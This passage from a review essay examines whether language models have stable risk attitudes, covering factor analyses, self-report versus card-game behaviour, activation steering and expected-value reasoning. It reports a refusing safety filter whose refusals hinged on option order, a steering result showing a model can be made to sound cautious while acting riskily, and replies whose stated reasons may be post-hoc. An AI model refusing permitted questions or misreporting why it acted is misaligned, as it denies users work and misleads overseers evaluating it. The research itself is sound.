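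Congruence can also be high just because all the loadings are positive. If one half gives loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and the other gives the same numbers in reverse order, φ is still 0.88. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), which compares simulated survey answers from 37 models with those of 263 Lithuanian employees, allowed for this by shuffling the items to estimate the congruence expected by chance. On a questionnaire about work engagement, 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance.

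Giving models personas is an easy way to enlarge the sample, but factors extracted from the personas' responses describe how a model plays characters, which *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) calls its "steerability". These responses could produce a very clear risk-attitude factor even if the models themselves all had the same risk attitude.

Including checkpoints from different stages of training adds real variation between systems, but pooling the stages can create a factor that is absent within each one. Suppose two risk measures are uncorrelated among base models and among assistants, but assistant training raises both by two within-stage standard deviations. In a sample with equal numbers of base models and assistants, the measures would correlate at 0.5. Plisiecki and colleagues note that some of the fit of their two-factor model comes from such differences between stages.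 It is safer to analyse each stage separately, then compare each base model with its assistant version to study what training changes.

### Cause or summary

Even a factor that replicates in new models might only summarise their scores. Peereboom and colleagues share Lin's causal view of validity, which requires the trait itself to produce the answers. They concede that a factor analysis can make this causal link plausible but can't prove it. The alternative is to treat the factor like a stock index, which describes how share prices move together but doesn't cause the movements.

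Correlations alone can't show whether a language model's risk-averse answers come from a single internal variable or from several separate habits. A single variable could make a model decline gambles, stop early in the card game and rate itself unlikely to go sky-diving. So could separate habits, such as imagining the worst outcome, repeating standard financial advice and avoiding anything that sounds reckless. If each habit affects several tasks, and some developers train for more of these habits than others do, the scores will correlate across language models and a one-factor model may fit well.

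Interventions are more informative. If the factor causes the scores and training raises it by one unit without affecting anything else, standardised scores on the four measures in the first example should rise by 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Buchanan and Foster showed that fine-tuning can give a model a chosen risk attitude in their portfolio task, but a change in one task could just as well be a change in one habit. The preferences they measured in twelve models also shifted with the prompt and violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change how a subject compares the others. Training Ouyang and colleagues' Mistral model on helpful answers had mixed effects, which count against a common cause unless that training also changed something else that affects the scores.

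Plisiecki and colleagues attribute their two factors to the way developers currently train assistants, and expect models trained towards a different ideal to differ along other dimensions. A risk-attitude factor might likewise hold for today's models but disappear when developers change their training methods. A factor that summarizes behavior well is enough for choosing the most cautious of several existing models. But a developer who trains a model to be more cautious on one task, and expects the caution to carry over to others, is relying on behavior across those tasks having a common cause.

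## Whether stated risk attitudes predict risky choices

If a model's answers to a questionnaire predicted its choices, developers could assess its risk attitude with a few dozen ratings instead of thousands of gambles. The ratings could also cover situations that nobody wants to stage, such as a market crash. In people, stated willingness to take risks predicts some real behaviour, including stock ownership, but it barely correlates with choices in laboratory tasks.

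The simplest test is whether language models that rate themselves as more willing to take risks also make riskier choices. Among the 50 models that Ouyang and colleagues tested, self-ratings were only weakly related to how the models bet, gambled or invested. Other studies help to explain why the link is weak and to show whether better questions would strengthen it.

### Personality questionnaires and the card task

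*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 instruction-tuned models, from a small Qwen model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model completed a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. It also did tasks that measured risk taking, stereotyping, readiness to adopt a user's opinion, and two kinds of honesty about its own confidence. The risk-taking task was a short version of the Columbia Card Task, in which the model states in advance how many of the 32 cards it will turn over.

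Each model did all of this under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repetition. Han and colleagues then estimated whether each model's behaviour changed along with its trait scores, and compared the direction of the change with findings from human studies, which suggest, for example, that extraverted people take more risks and conscientious people take fewer.

About 24% of the associations between self-descriptions and behaviour were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold, so the two do seem to change together in some models. But 52% of the significant associations went in the same direction as in humans, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Only Qwen3 235B matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, in 82% of cases.

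In the card task, none of the six traits had a significant effect on the number of cards when all the models were pooled. Within the Qwen family, higher self-regulation scores were associated with fewer cards, as expected. But when a prompt told the models to be highly self-regulated, their questionnaire scores rose sharply and their card choices did not reliably change.

Much of this analysis compares one model with itself under different settings, so it could not detect a fixed risk attitude. The results are good evidence that small changes in how a model describes itself don't carry over to its behaviour, but weaker evidence about whether models that describe themselves as bolder make riskier choices than other models.

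### The objection that the Big Five are too broad

The Big Five don't predict single behaviours well in people either. They describe what someone is like on average over many situations, and Kocielnik and colleagues note that the traits' correlations with particular behaviours rarely exceed 0.20 in people. A model could therefore resemble a person perfectly and still produce few significant associations.

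This objection explains the 24% better than the 52%. Suppose every association had a true correlation of 0.20 in the human direction, and each test used 27 observations, one for each combination of settings. About 17% of the tests would then be significant, and about 99% of those would go in the human direction. Weak, human-like traits should therefore produce few significant results, but they shouldn't produce nearly as many in the wrong direction as in the right one.

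The Big Five inventory is an odd choice for predicting how many cards a model will turn over, because it never mentions gambling, money or risk. It would be fairer to ask the model about the task it is going to do.

### Asking about the card game itself

In June 2026 Kocielnik and colleagues ran such a test on 11 models. They compared the Big Five with a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that the best predictor of an action is the intention to do that specific action. A meta-analysis of human studies found a correlation of about 0.47 between such intentions and behaviour.

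Before the card game, the model read a description of a loss-averse or gain-seeking strategy. It then rated statements about that strategy from 1 to 7, for instance that it intended to follow the strategy throughout the next 20 rounds. In each round it saw the number of loss cards, the gain per card and the penalty, and chose how many cards to turn over.

The researchers scored how well the choices fitted the strategy in the questionnaire. Turning over few cards fits the loss-averse strategy well and the gain-seeking one poorly. With two strategies and 27 settings, there were 54 pairs of an intention and a score for each model.

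Unlike a design that varies only the settings, this one can detect a fixed attitude. A consistently cautious model should endorse the loss-averse strategy, reject the gain-seeking one, and turn over few cards every time. Its intentions and scores would correlate even if the settings made no difference.

When the questionnaire and the game took place in the same conversation, intentions correlated with card play at 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.30). The best correlation for the Big Five was 0.06, and its interval included zero. The objection was partly right, since specific questions predicted play better than broad ones, but 0.22 is still well below the human benchmark of 0.47.

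A general tendency to give high ratings doesn't explain the correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues cancelled out any such tendency by subtracting each model's rating of the loss-averse strategy from its rating of the gain-seeking one under the same settings. They did the same with the numbers of cards. The two differences correlated at 0.46, which is stronger than the original correlation.

The correlation averaged 0.22 but varied widely between models. It was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 0.53 for Qwen3 235B, 0.50 for Mistral Large and 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was not significant in the other seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it was −0.21. The published interval covers the error in measuring these 11 models, but not the uncertainty from which models were included. If we treat the 11 correlations as a sample from a larger population of models, the interval around the average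 runs from about −0.03 to 0.44. A separate regression in the paper that allows for differences between models gave a coefficient of 0.30, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.54. Stated intentions are probably somewhat related to card play in the average model, but a developer couldn't assume that they are in any particular one.

### Common cause or priming

In a shared conversation, the model can still see the questionnaire and its own answers while it plays. The correlation could come from a stable risk attitude or from the model making choices that match its earlier answers.

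One possible explanation is that a lasting feature of the model, such as an effect of its training, leads it both to endorse the loss-averse strategy and to turn over few cards. The questionnaire would then reveal a disposition the model already had.

The other possibility is priming, in which answering the questionnaire changes how the model plays. A model that has just written that it is committed to a gain-seeking strategy may turn over more cards to match what it wrote. Its answers would then predict its behaviour only while they remained in its context.

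To distinguish the two, Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, using the card game and three other tasks. In one, the model answers a moral dilemma and then learns that the user prefers the opposite answer. In another, it states its confidence in an answer twice. The third measures implicit bias by having the model assign words such as "career" and "family" to social groups. The table gives the average correlation between self-report and behaviour.

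| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Agreeing with the user | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The correlation in the user task is clearly due to priming, because it disappears in separate conversations. In the honesty task, most of the correlation remains, which suggests a common cause. The correlation for implicit bias also remains, but it is negative. The more firmly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were.

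In the card game, the correlation fell by 0.10 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.26), which is consistent both with no priming and with priming that accounts for the entire 0.22.

The number of cards turned over is stronger evidence of priming. Models turned over an average of 8.9 cards without a questionnaire, 8.1 after the questionnaire about the loss-averse strategy, and 18.9 after the one about the gain-seeking strategy. So they were already playing much as the loss-averse strategy recommends before they saw any questionnaire. Answering questions about the gain-seeking strategy more than doubled the number of cards, although the models had no instruction to follow it.

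Even the Big Five inventory raised the average to 13.2 cards. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that any self-report primes the model with traits or values and so influences what it does next. But any long text before the game might have the same effect. A questionnaire of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as geography, would help distinguish these explanations.

It is also unclear whether the questions or the answers cause the priming. An experimenter could test this by keeping the questions and replacing the model's answers with invented ones. Suppose a model rejected the gain-seeking strategy and the experimenter changed its answer to an endorsement. If the model then turned over more cards than it did with its original answer in the conversation, the answers themselves would be affecting its choices.

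The separate-conversation correlation of 0.12 is less negligible than it looks, because both measures are noisy. Self-reports about the card game correlated at only 0.23 between the two kinds of session, and the numbers of cards at 0.41. Two measures this unreliable can't be expected to correlate above about √(0.23 × 0.41), or 0.31. The observed correlation is a little over a third of that maximum, which is rough because the questionnaire was in view during the game in only one kind of session. Stated and actual caution in the card game may well have a modest common cause, but this experiment can't establish it.

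Suppose a bank asks a model about its attitude to risk and then lets it trade in the same conversation. Answering the questions may change how the model trades, so the bank can't treat the answers as a measure of what it would have done if it hadn't been asked. To predict ordinary behaviour, the bank should ask about risk in one conversation and observe the model's choices in another.

### Questions written for language models

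Another explanation for the gap is that human questionnaires describe the wrong traits, since language models may differ from one another in ways that the Big Five don't cover. Contreras tested this in June 2026 with 300 items written for language models, about behavior such as refusing harmless requests, adding unrequested disclaimers, and agreeing with users too readily.

The 25 models' answers produced the five factors mentioned earlier, which Contreras named Responsiveness, Deference, Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity. Internal consistency was at least 0.93 for each, higher than for most human questionnaires, but high internal consistency does not guarantee that a questionnaire predicts behaviour.

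To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests that let models show these traits without requiring them to. Each model answered every request five times, for 2,500 answers in total. Three language models rated all the answers on the five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

Self-reports correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The scales closest to risk attitude did no better:

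- Boldness, which covers original, confident and opinionated answers, correlated with the ratings at 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47).
- Guardedness, which covers caution and the refusal of ambiguous requests, correlated at −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16).

Noise in the ratings can't explain these results. Human raters and language-model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The human ratings of Guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, the highest of the five, so they could have correlated with self-reports at up to about 0.76. The observed correlation was −0.14, or −0.18 after correcting for unreliability. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

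The interval for Boldness is much less informative because it includes both zero and 0.40, which would be a useful correlation. With only 25 models, the data are stronger evidence against a strong average correlation across the five traits than against a moderate correlation for Boldness alone.

Contreras also found that two kinds of self-report disagreed. In 240 of the 300 items, the model rated a statement about itself, and in the other 60 it chose what it would do in a described situation. When both kinds of item concerned the same trait, their rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model's general description of itself therefore did not predict even its stated choices in specific situations.

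Neither Boldness nor Guardedness is a risk attitude in the sense used here. A model can refuse a borderline chemistry question and still accept every favourable gamble, and a model with strong opinions about films may prefer a guaranteed sum of money to a gamble. The study shows that stable self-descriptions can fail to predict behaviour even when the questions suit the subjects, but we can't infer from it how well a good questionnaire about gambles would predict choices between gambles.

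The results are also a reason to be cautious about using a language model to score risky behaviour. On Responsiveness, which roughly means being an engaged and adaptable assistant, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04), but it was one of several differences, any of which could have stood out by chance. If Contreras had used only the language-model judges, the Responsiveness scale would have looked valid.

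Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared 17 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with the reference letters, housing recommendations and moral advice the models wrote. The scores did not match this behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to show more prejudice in their writing.

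### Validity as a causal relationship

Most of this evidence consists of correlations. The psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2004 that correlations alone can't make a test valid. On their causal view, which Lin applies to language models, the attribute must exist and influence the scores.

The causal view excludes some measures that predict well. Among OpenAI's models, for example, newer ones have certainty equivalents closer to risk neutrality. A model's release date would therefore help predict its choices, but it isn't a measure of risk attitude, because the attitude doesn't influence the date.

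The distinction matters even to a developer who only wants to predict what a model will do. Suppose cautious-sounding models currently make cautious choices because the same companies happen to train for both. If one of those companies trained its next model only to sound cautious, the questionnaire would no longer predict the choices of that model, which is the one that would most need checking.

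The causal view therefore favours experiments that try to change the attribute itself, for example through training. Researchers can also alter a language model's internal state while it answers and check whether its questionnaire answers and card choices change together.

### Steering what a model says and what it does

In October 2026 Kocielnik and colleagues ran this experiment on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern, or direction, to a model's internal state, the long list of numbers it produces after each layer of processing.

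To find a direction for risk taking, a researcher can give the model risk-seeking and risk-averse texts, average its internal states for each kind, and subtract one average from the other. The model then answers with the altered state

h′ = h + ασv

Here h is the original state and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The number σ is how much the model's states normally vary along that direction, and α is the dose. At the standard dose of 1, steering moves the state by σ.

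This intervention has an advantage over a prompt because it is the same in every test. A questionnaire and a card game give the model different text, but the researchers could add the same direction during both. They also kept the two in separate conversations so neither could prime the other.

The behavioural tests were the card game and the balloon game, in versions where the model states its choice in advance. The questionnaires were the DOSPERT and a Big Five inventory, which the researchers scored by how closely the answers resembled the personality profile of human risk takers. The researchers steered each model towards risk and then away from it, and called the difference in results the swing.

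The nine ways of deriving a direction fall into four groups:

- Three use descriptions of people who take or avoid risks, such as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure".
- Two use Big Five profiles that are typical of risk takers but don't mention risk.
- Two use instructions for the task, such as to turn over as many cards as possible.
- Two use the model's own choices. The researchers sorted versions of the game by how far the model would go in each, then compared its internal states in the boldest and the most cautious cases.

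Adding any direction disturbs a model a little, so the researchers also tried eight random directions in each model. They counted an effect only if its swing was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average swing of the random directions and went the intended way. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and task passed this control, and the median swing, measured in standard deviations of the random swings.

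| Source of the direction | Behavioural tests passed | Median swing, behaviour | Median swing, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk takers | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |

Directions derived from trait descriptions passed the control in 31 of 40 tests of self-report but in none of the 40 behavioural tests. They made the models describe themselves as bigger risk takers without making them take more risks. Directions derived from the models' own choices had very large effects on behaviour and almost none on the questionnaires.

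The effects of the own-choice directions were also specific to one game, falling on average to 7% of their original size (3% to 13%) in the other game. One direction derived from balloon choices had a swing of 1.63 in log-odds on the balloon game, equivalent to raising the probability of a large number of pumps from 31% to 69%. On the card game its swing was 0.03, equivalent to less than one percentage point.

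Task instructions seem to be the exception, because they affected both behaviour and self-reports. But an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible might simply make the model more likely to give large numbers. The researchers identified twelve directions for such shortcuts, including large quantities, task wording and the answer format, and removed them from the steering directions. The task-instruction directions then kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the own-choice directions, which was too little to pass the control at any dose.

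In another experiment, the researchers combined a direction that affects behaviour with one that affects self-report. When both pointed towards risk or both away from it, self-report and behaviour moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report direction, self-report and behaviour moved opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's internals could therefore make it sound more cautious while making it take more risks.

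The blends also illustrate the causal view. Self-report and behaviour agreed in the first kind of blend, but only because the researchers had shifted each separately. Anyone who saw only the outputs could easily have attributed the agreement to a single risk attitude.

### What the steering results support

These results are good evidence that, in four small models, the features that trait descriptions activate have little to do with card and balloon choices. They are weaker evidence that the models have no risk attitude that influences both self-reports and behaviour, because the nine methods may not have found the direction that represents it.

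One reason for doubt is that the trait directions had much weaker effects than the descriptions they were derived from. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models those descriptions as ordinary prompts. At the standard dose, the thrill-seeking direction had only about 1% of the matching prompt's effect on behaviour and 6% of its effect on self-report. At eight times that dose, the figures were 7% and 21%. A direction that captures so little of a description could miss the part that affects behaviour.

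Prompting the models with trait descriptions also changed their self-reports much more than their behaviour, though the imbalance was smaller than with steering. In the median model, changes in behaviour made up 12% to 19% of the combined change in behaviour and self-report, measured in log-odds, compared with 3% to 6% with steering.

The own-choice directions have a different weakness. They come from comparing games in which a model would turn over many cards with games in which it would turn over few. A sensible player turns over more cards when there are fewer loss cards or larger gains, so the directions may represent how favourable the game is rather than how much the model likes risk. In that case, adding one would make the model play more boldly by making the game look safer, without changing its attitude to risk.

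This would also explain why the effects don't carry over. Signs of a favourable card game, such as a small number of loss cards, have no counterpart in a balloon game where the bursting point is unknown. The 7% is therefore weaker evidence against a general risk attitude than it appears. Researchers could find a better direction by fine-tuning a model to be more cautious and comparing its internal states with those of the original model on the same games. They could then test whether the difference changes choices in a game that was not part of the training.

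Another limitation is that this kind of steering assumes a risk attitude corresponds to a single direction that can be added to the model's middle layers. If the attitude depends on a combination of features, or works differently in different contexts, a fixed direction could fail to change it. Stronger steering along the trait directions didn't help, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the steering was too weak.

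The results may also not hold for larger models or for models that reason before they choose. The researchers read each choice from the next-token probabilities, so the models could not reason first. In the balloon game, valid answers received only about 4% of the probability, because the models rarely began their reply with a bare number. The card game results are more trustworthy, because valid answers received 98% of the probability.

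Training may link self-report and behaviour even though steering does not. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking, which would be expected if behaviour and self-report had a common cause. However, Ouyang and colleagues' training on helpful answers pushed bets and self-ratings in opposite directions. Whether training affects both may depend on what the training examples have in common.

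Finally, people might respond to steering in much the same way, since they show a similar gap between self-reports and choices. If researchers could stimulate people's brains to make them describe themselves as thrill-seekers, their card choices might hardly change either. But evidence from outside the laboratory supports human self-reports. For language models, Contreras's comparison of self-reports with ordinary answers to users is closer to that kind of evidence than a card game is, and the self-reports of the 25 models predicted very little about those answers.

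## Expected-value calculation as a rival explanation of stable choices

A model can give the same answer under every wording without having any attitude to risk. It may calculate the gamble's expected value, compare it with the sure amount and choose whichever is larger. Offered a certain 9 tokens or a 50% chance of 20, such a model gambles because the gamble's expected value is 10. The calculation is the same whether the prompt is worded like a contract or a game show.

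Mikaelson and colleagues propose expected-value calculation as an explanation for their own results. Over successive generations of OpenAI's models, choices became more stable and moved closer to risk neutrality, as they would if newer models increasingly calculated expected values. If this explanation is right, models should come closer to risk neutrality when the prompt makes the calculation easier. The size of the sums, who receives them and the accompanying story should not affect the choices.

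### Making the calculation easier

The older OpenAI models were closer to risk neutrality when the sure amounts were presented together rather than separately, and when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. Both changes make it easier to compute and compare expected values, and neither is an obvious reason for a cautious model to take more risk.

Models trained to reason follow expected value more closely than conversational models do. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people and with a hypothetical agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1, and the leading conversational models' at less than 0.5. The reasoning models also largely ignored the order of the options and whether the prompt described gains or losses, while the conversational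 models reacted strongly to both. These results come from three basic pairs of gambles, though, presented in many ways. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), turning on reasoning similarly made choices switch more sharply around the point of equal expected value.

Models aren't always risk-neutral when the arithmetic is easy. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task, the prompt included each portfolio's expected return, so there was nothing to calculate, yet all twelve models were risk-averse. They had to answer with a single token, and the prompt also included the standard deviation, which may have led them to take it into account.

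Insensitivity to wording also seems to depend on the task. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models gave advice on high-stakes decisions, and all of them leaned more towards risk when the prompt described the outcomes as losses. The researchers retested three of the models with reworded prompts and found an average effect just as large. One of the three was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues had classed as a reasoning model that hardly reacts to such framing. A model may therefore calculate expected value when given a bare lottery but not when a user asks for advice.

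### The same gamble for different recipients

Mikaelson and colleagues put nine models through 21 situations. Eight of these used the familiar gamble for 20 tokens or nothing, but varied who received the tokens and what the tokens were for. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B chose in much the same way for themselves, for a human and for another AI. The other five models did not, as their certainty equivalents in tokens show:

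| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |

All five models were most cautious when choosing for a human. Comparing the two numbers can't explain this, because the numbers are the same for every recipient. But the caution may not reflect the models' own attitude to risk either. The prompt asked the model to estimate what the person would want, and a model that believes people dislike risk should choose cautiously for them.

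In other versions, the final number of tokens determined how many extra processor cores an AI would receive, how strongly its later answers would be steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a human would get. Of 42 usable comparisons with the plain gamble, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. Claude Opus 5 became about half a token more cautious when its own tokens determined the number of processor cores and a full token more cautious when they determined steering, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not shift at all.

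### Separating the story from the numbers

The other thirteen situations were realistic scenarios, such as choosing a crop for a region in drought or a fund for teachers' pensions. These differ in their numbers as well as their stories, so a model that looks cautious about pensions might only be reacting to the size or spread of the payoffs. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore gave each model 16 bare gambles for dollars, with expected values from $4 to $200 and standard deviations from 15% to 100% of the expected value. They expressed each certainty equivalent as its position between the low payoff L and the high payoff H:

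u = (certainty equivalent − L) / (H − L)

A value of 0.5 means risk neutrality. From the bare gambles they estimated how each model's u depends on expected value and spread, and then calculated

context effect = observed u − u predicted for a bare gamble with the same numbers

Suppose a fund returns 12% or 2% a year with equal probability, and a model is indifferent between this fund and a guaranteed 5%. Its u is then 0.3. If the predicted u for a bare gamble with the same numbers is 0.48, the effect of the pension story is 0.3 − 0.48 = −0.18.

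In four model families, the context effects almost disappeared from one generation to the next. The table shows in how many of the 21 situations the story shifted u by clearly more than half a step on the list of sure amounts.

| Older model | Situations | Newer model | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 |
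| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 |

The pension fund was the one remaining situation in all three cases. These newer models treated almost every scenario as a numerical problem, as the calculation hypothesis predicts.

The expected-value explanation fits GLM-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick less well. GLM valued an even chance of $8 at about $2.75 and an even chance of $400 at about $65, although it had been close to risk-neutral when playing for tokens. Llama took more risk in each of the 21 situations than in bare gambles with the same numbers. When reasoning about the bare gambles, it treated the decision maker's risk attitude as unspecified and assumed a default, which was sometimes risk-neutral and sometimes risk-averse. Its choices in bare gambles therefore seem to reflect an assumption about the person it is advising.

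### Claude Opus 5 and fixed thresholds

Claude Opus 5 is the main exception among the newest models. It was more cautious than expected from the numbers alone in nine of the thirteen realistic scenarios, and risk-seeking in none. The effect was largest in the scenario about its own autonomy, where it could choose a guaranteed number of decisions without human review or a gamble that would allow it either 80 or 10 out of 100. The gamble's expected value is 45, but in one reply Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14. It wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight could catch its errors. When Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were offered a guaranteed 34, they calculated the expected value of 45 and chose the gamble.

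Opus 5 evidently doesn't maximise the number in the prompt, but it is less clear whether it is averse to risk. A model that assigns no value to more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it. Such a model would make the same choice if the gamble were replaced by a guaranteed 45.

Another experiment shows that choices can be stable and still far from expected value. Changing the wording and format moved u by 0.01 to 0.06 in three scenarios where the bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. The same changes moved u by 0.15 to 0.24 in three scenarios where the bad outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue. Choices in both groups of scenarios started equally far from risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that choices are stable when the scenario leads a model to a single rule, whether that rule is to maximise expected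 value or to avoid any risk of a bridge closure.

The rival explanation extends beyond expected-value calculation, since any rule that a model applies consistently will produce stable choices. Six scenarios are a small sample, but they are enough to show that stability can have other sources.

### Large stakes and diminishing value

Four of the six models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested at different stakes became more risk-averse as the expected value rose from $10 to $10 million. This shift is harder to reconcile with a simple comparison of numbers, because a model that only picked the larger number would have behaved identically at every scale. The prompt included the expected value, so the larger sums can't have confused the models.

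A more sensible calculation could still produce this pattern, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. In this experiment the gamble paid half or one and a half times its expected value. Suppose a model calculates for someone with $100,000 in savings whose utility is the logarithm of total wealth. To avoid the gamble, it should give up almost none of the expected value when that value is $10, about 6% at $100,000 and about 13% at $10 million. The model would be maximising expected utility throughout, and its caution would grow because of the diminishing value of money, not a dislike of uncertainty.

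Diminishing value doesn't explain Claude Sonnet 5's results at low stakes so easily. The model gave up about 10% at an expected value of $10, but a person with savings would value the fifteenth dollar almost as much as the fifth. Diminishing value could explain the 10% only if the model treated the prize as nearly all the money the person had.

Some writers define risk aversion as placing less value on each additional unit of a resource. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value resources this way, so that they would choose a sure $40 over an even chance of $100. The reason for that preference makes little difference if the aim is to make an AI accept a modest payment instead of gambling on a rebellion, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the same caution will appear with a different good.

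A second gamble can help separate the diminishing value of extra tokens from aversion to risk itself. Suppose a subject finds 8 tokens exactly as good as an even chance of 20 or nothing. It might value x tokens at x^0.76, or it might value every token equally but give the better outcome a weight of 40% instead of 50%. An even chance of 10 or 20 tokens would distinguish these explanations, since the subject should value it at about 14.8 tokens under the first and 14 under the second.

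### Sharp switches and ties

A model that calculates expected values should switch abruptly from the gamble to the sure amount once the sure amount is large enough, whereas people usually switch gradually. Mikaelson and colleagues measure this by the range of sure amounts over which the share of sure choices rises from 25% to 75%. If the share is 25% at 8 tokens and 75% at 11, the range is three steps wide. They count a switch as gradual if the range covers at least one full step. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several situations, and the other models rarely or never did.

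Expected-value calculation would produce a sharp switch, but a sharp switch alone is weak evidence of calculation. Models that never risk closing the bridge also switch sharply, as does any model whose logits respond strongly to small differences in value.

Choices between options with equal expected value are more informative, because a model can't make them on expected value alone. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5-nano gambled 99.9% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value, 0.2% when it had the lower, and 14% when the two options were equal. GPT-5.2's rates were 99%, 3% and 28%. Both models nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value, and they mostly chose the certain option when the two were equal.

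The preference for certainty in a tie may be a very weak aversion to risk, or a habit of taking the sure amount unless there is a reason to gamble. Some of the ties also involved possible losses, which the models may have avoided. Slightly improving the gamble would help distinguish these explanations. If a model with a certainty equivalent of 9.5 tokens began to gamble against 10 sure tokens as soon as the gamble's expected value reached 10.1, a rule for ties would explain its choices without any risk attitude.

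### What the models write about their choices

Models' written reasoning is more direct evidence of how they choose. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other language models code the reasoning in 13,538 replies where a model chose the option with the lower expected value, and in a sample of replies where it chose the higher one.

Newer models became more consistent by relying more often on expected-value calculations, which older models could already do. Most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies that went against it, and outside the GLM family arithmetic mistakes explained at most 5% of these choices. Older models more often based their choice on the story instead of the calculation. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

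This supports the rival explanation if the written reasons are the real ones. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that they may not be, and two of Claude Opus 5's replies about the pension fund show why. In both, the alternative to the gamble was a guaranteed 5% a year. One reply rejected the gamble, saying the guaranteed fund was better for an investor with a risk-aversion coefficient of about 5, where 0 is risk-neutral. The other accepted the gamble, saying the gamble was better even with a coefficient of 10.

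Both calculations can be justified, depending on the time horizon. The second reply's figure is right for a single year's return. For wealth after ten years, a coefficient of 5 makes the gamble worth only about 3.7% a year, so the guaranteed 5% is better. Opus 5 may have chosen first and then found a calculation to match. A researcher could test this by inserting a false expected value into a model's reasoning and checking whether the model chooses the option that value favors.

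The expected value of a gamble depends on which quantity the model averages. The pension gamble has an average annual return of 7%, but its expected wealth after ten years is the same as that from a guaranteed 8% a year. If the guaranteed return is 7.5%, a model that averages returns should take the guarantee, and one that averages final wealth should gamble. The coders found 82 replies that used a more specialised quantity of this kind, mostly from newer models and mostly about the pension fund. This could explain why otherwise consistent models answered the pension questions inconsistently.

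### Refusals as missing data

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused every question about its own tokens, even when the tokens had no stated use. It also refused 70% of the calls for scenarios about AI systems and 33% of those about human affairs. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did not refuse any questions.

In the autonomy scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and only 1% when the sure option came first, although the decision was the same. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason, and a filter's reaction to a phrase is weak evidence of the model's attitude to risk. These details don't support the study's introduction, which describes the refusals as more extreme risk aversion.

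Ignoring the refusals would also be a mistake, because the remaining answers may not be typical. Suppose the model chooses the sure option in half of the 11% of gamble-first prompts that it answers. If it had answered all of them, the share of sure choices could have been anywhere from 5.5% to 94.5%. Presenting each order equally often would also no longer cancel out order effects. For every 100 prompts in each order, the model would give 99 answers with the sure option first and 11 with the gamble first, so 90% of the data would come from one order.

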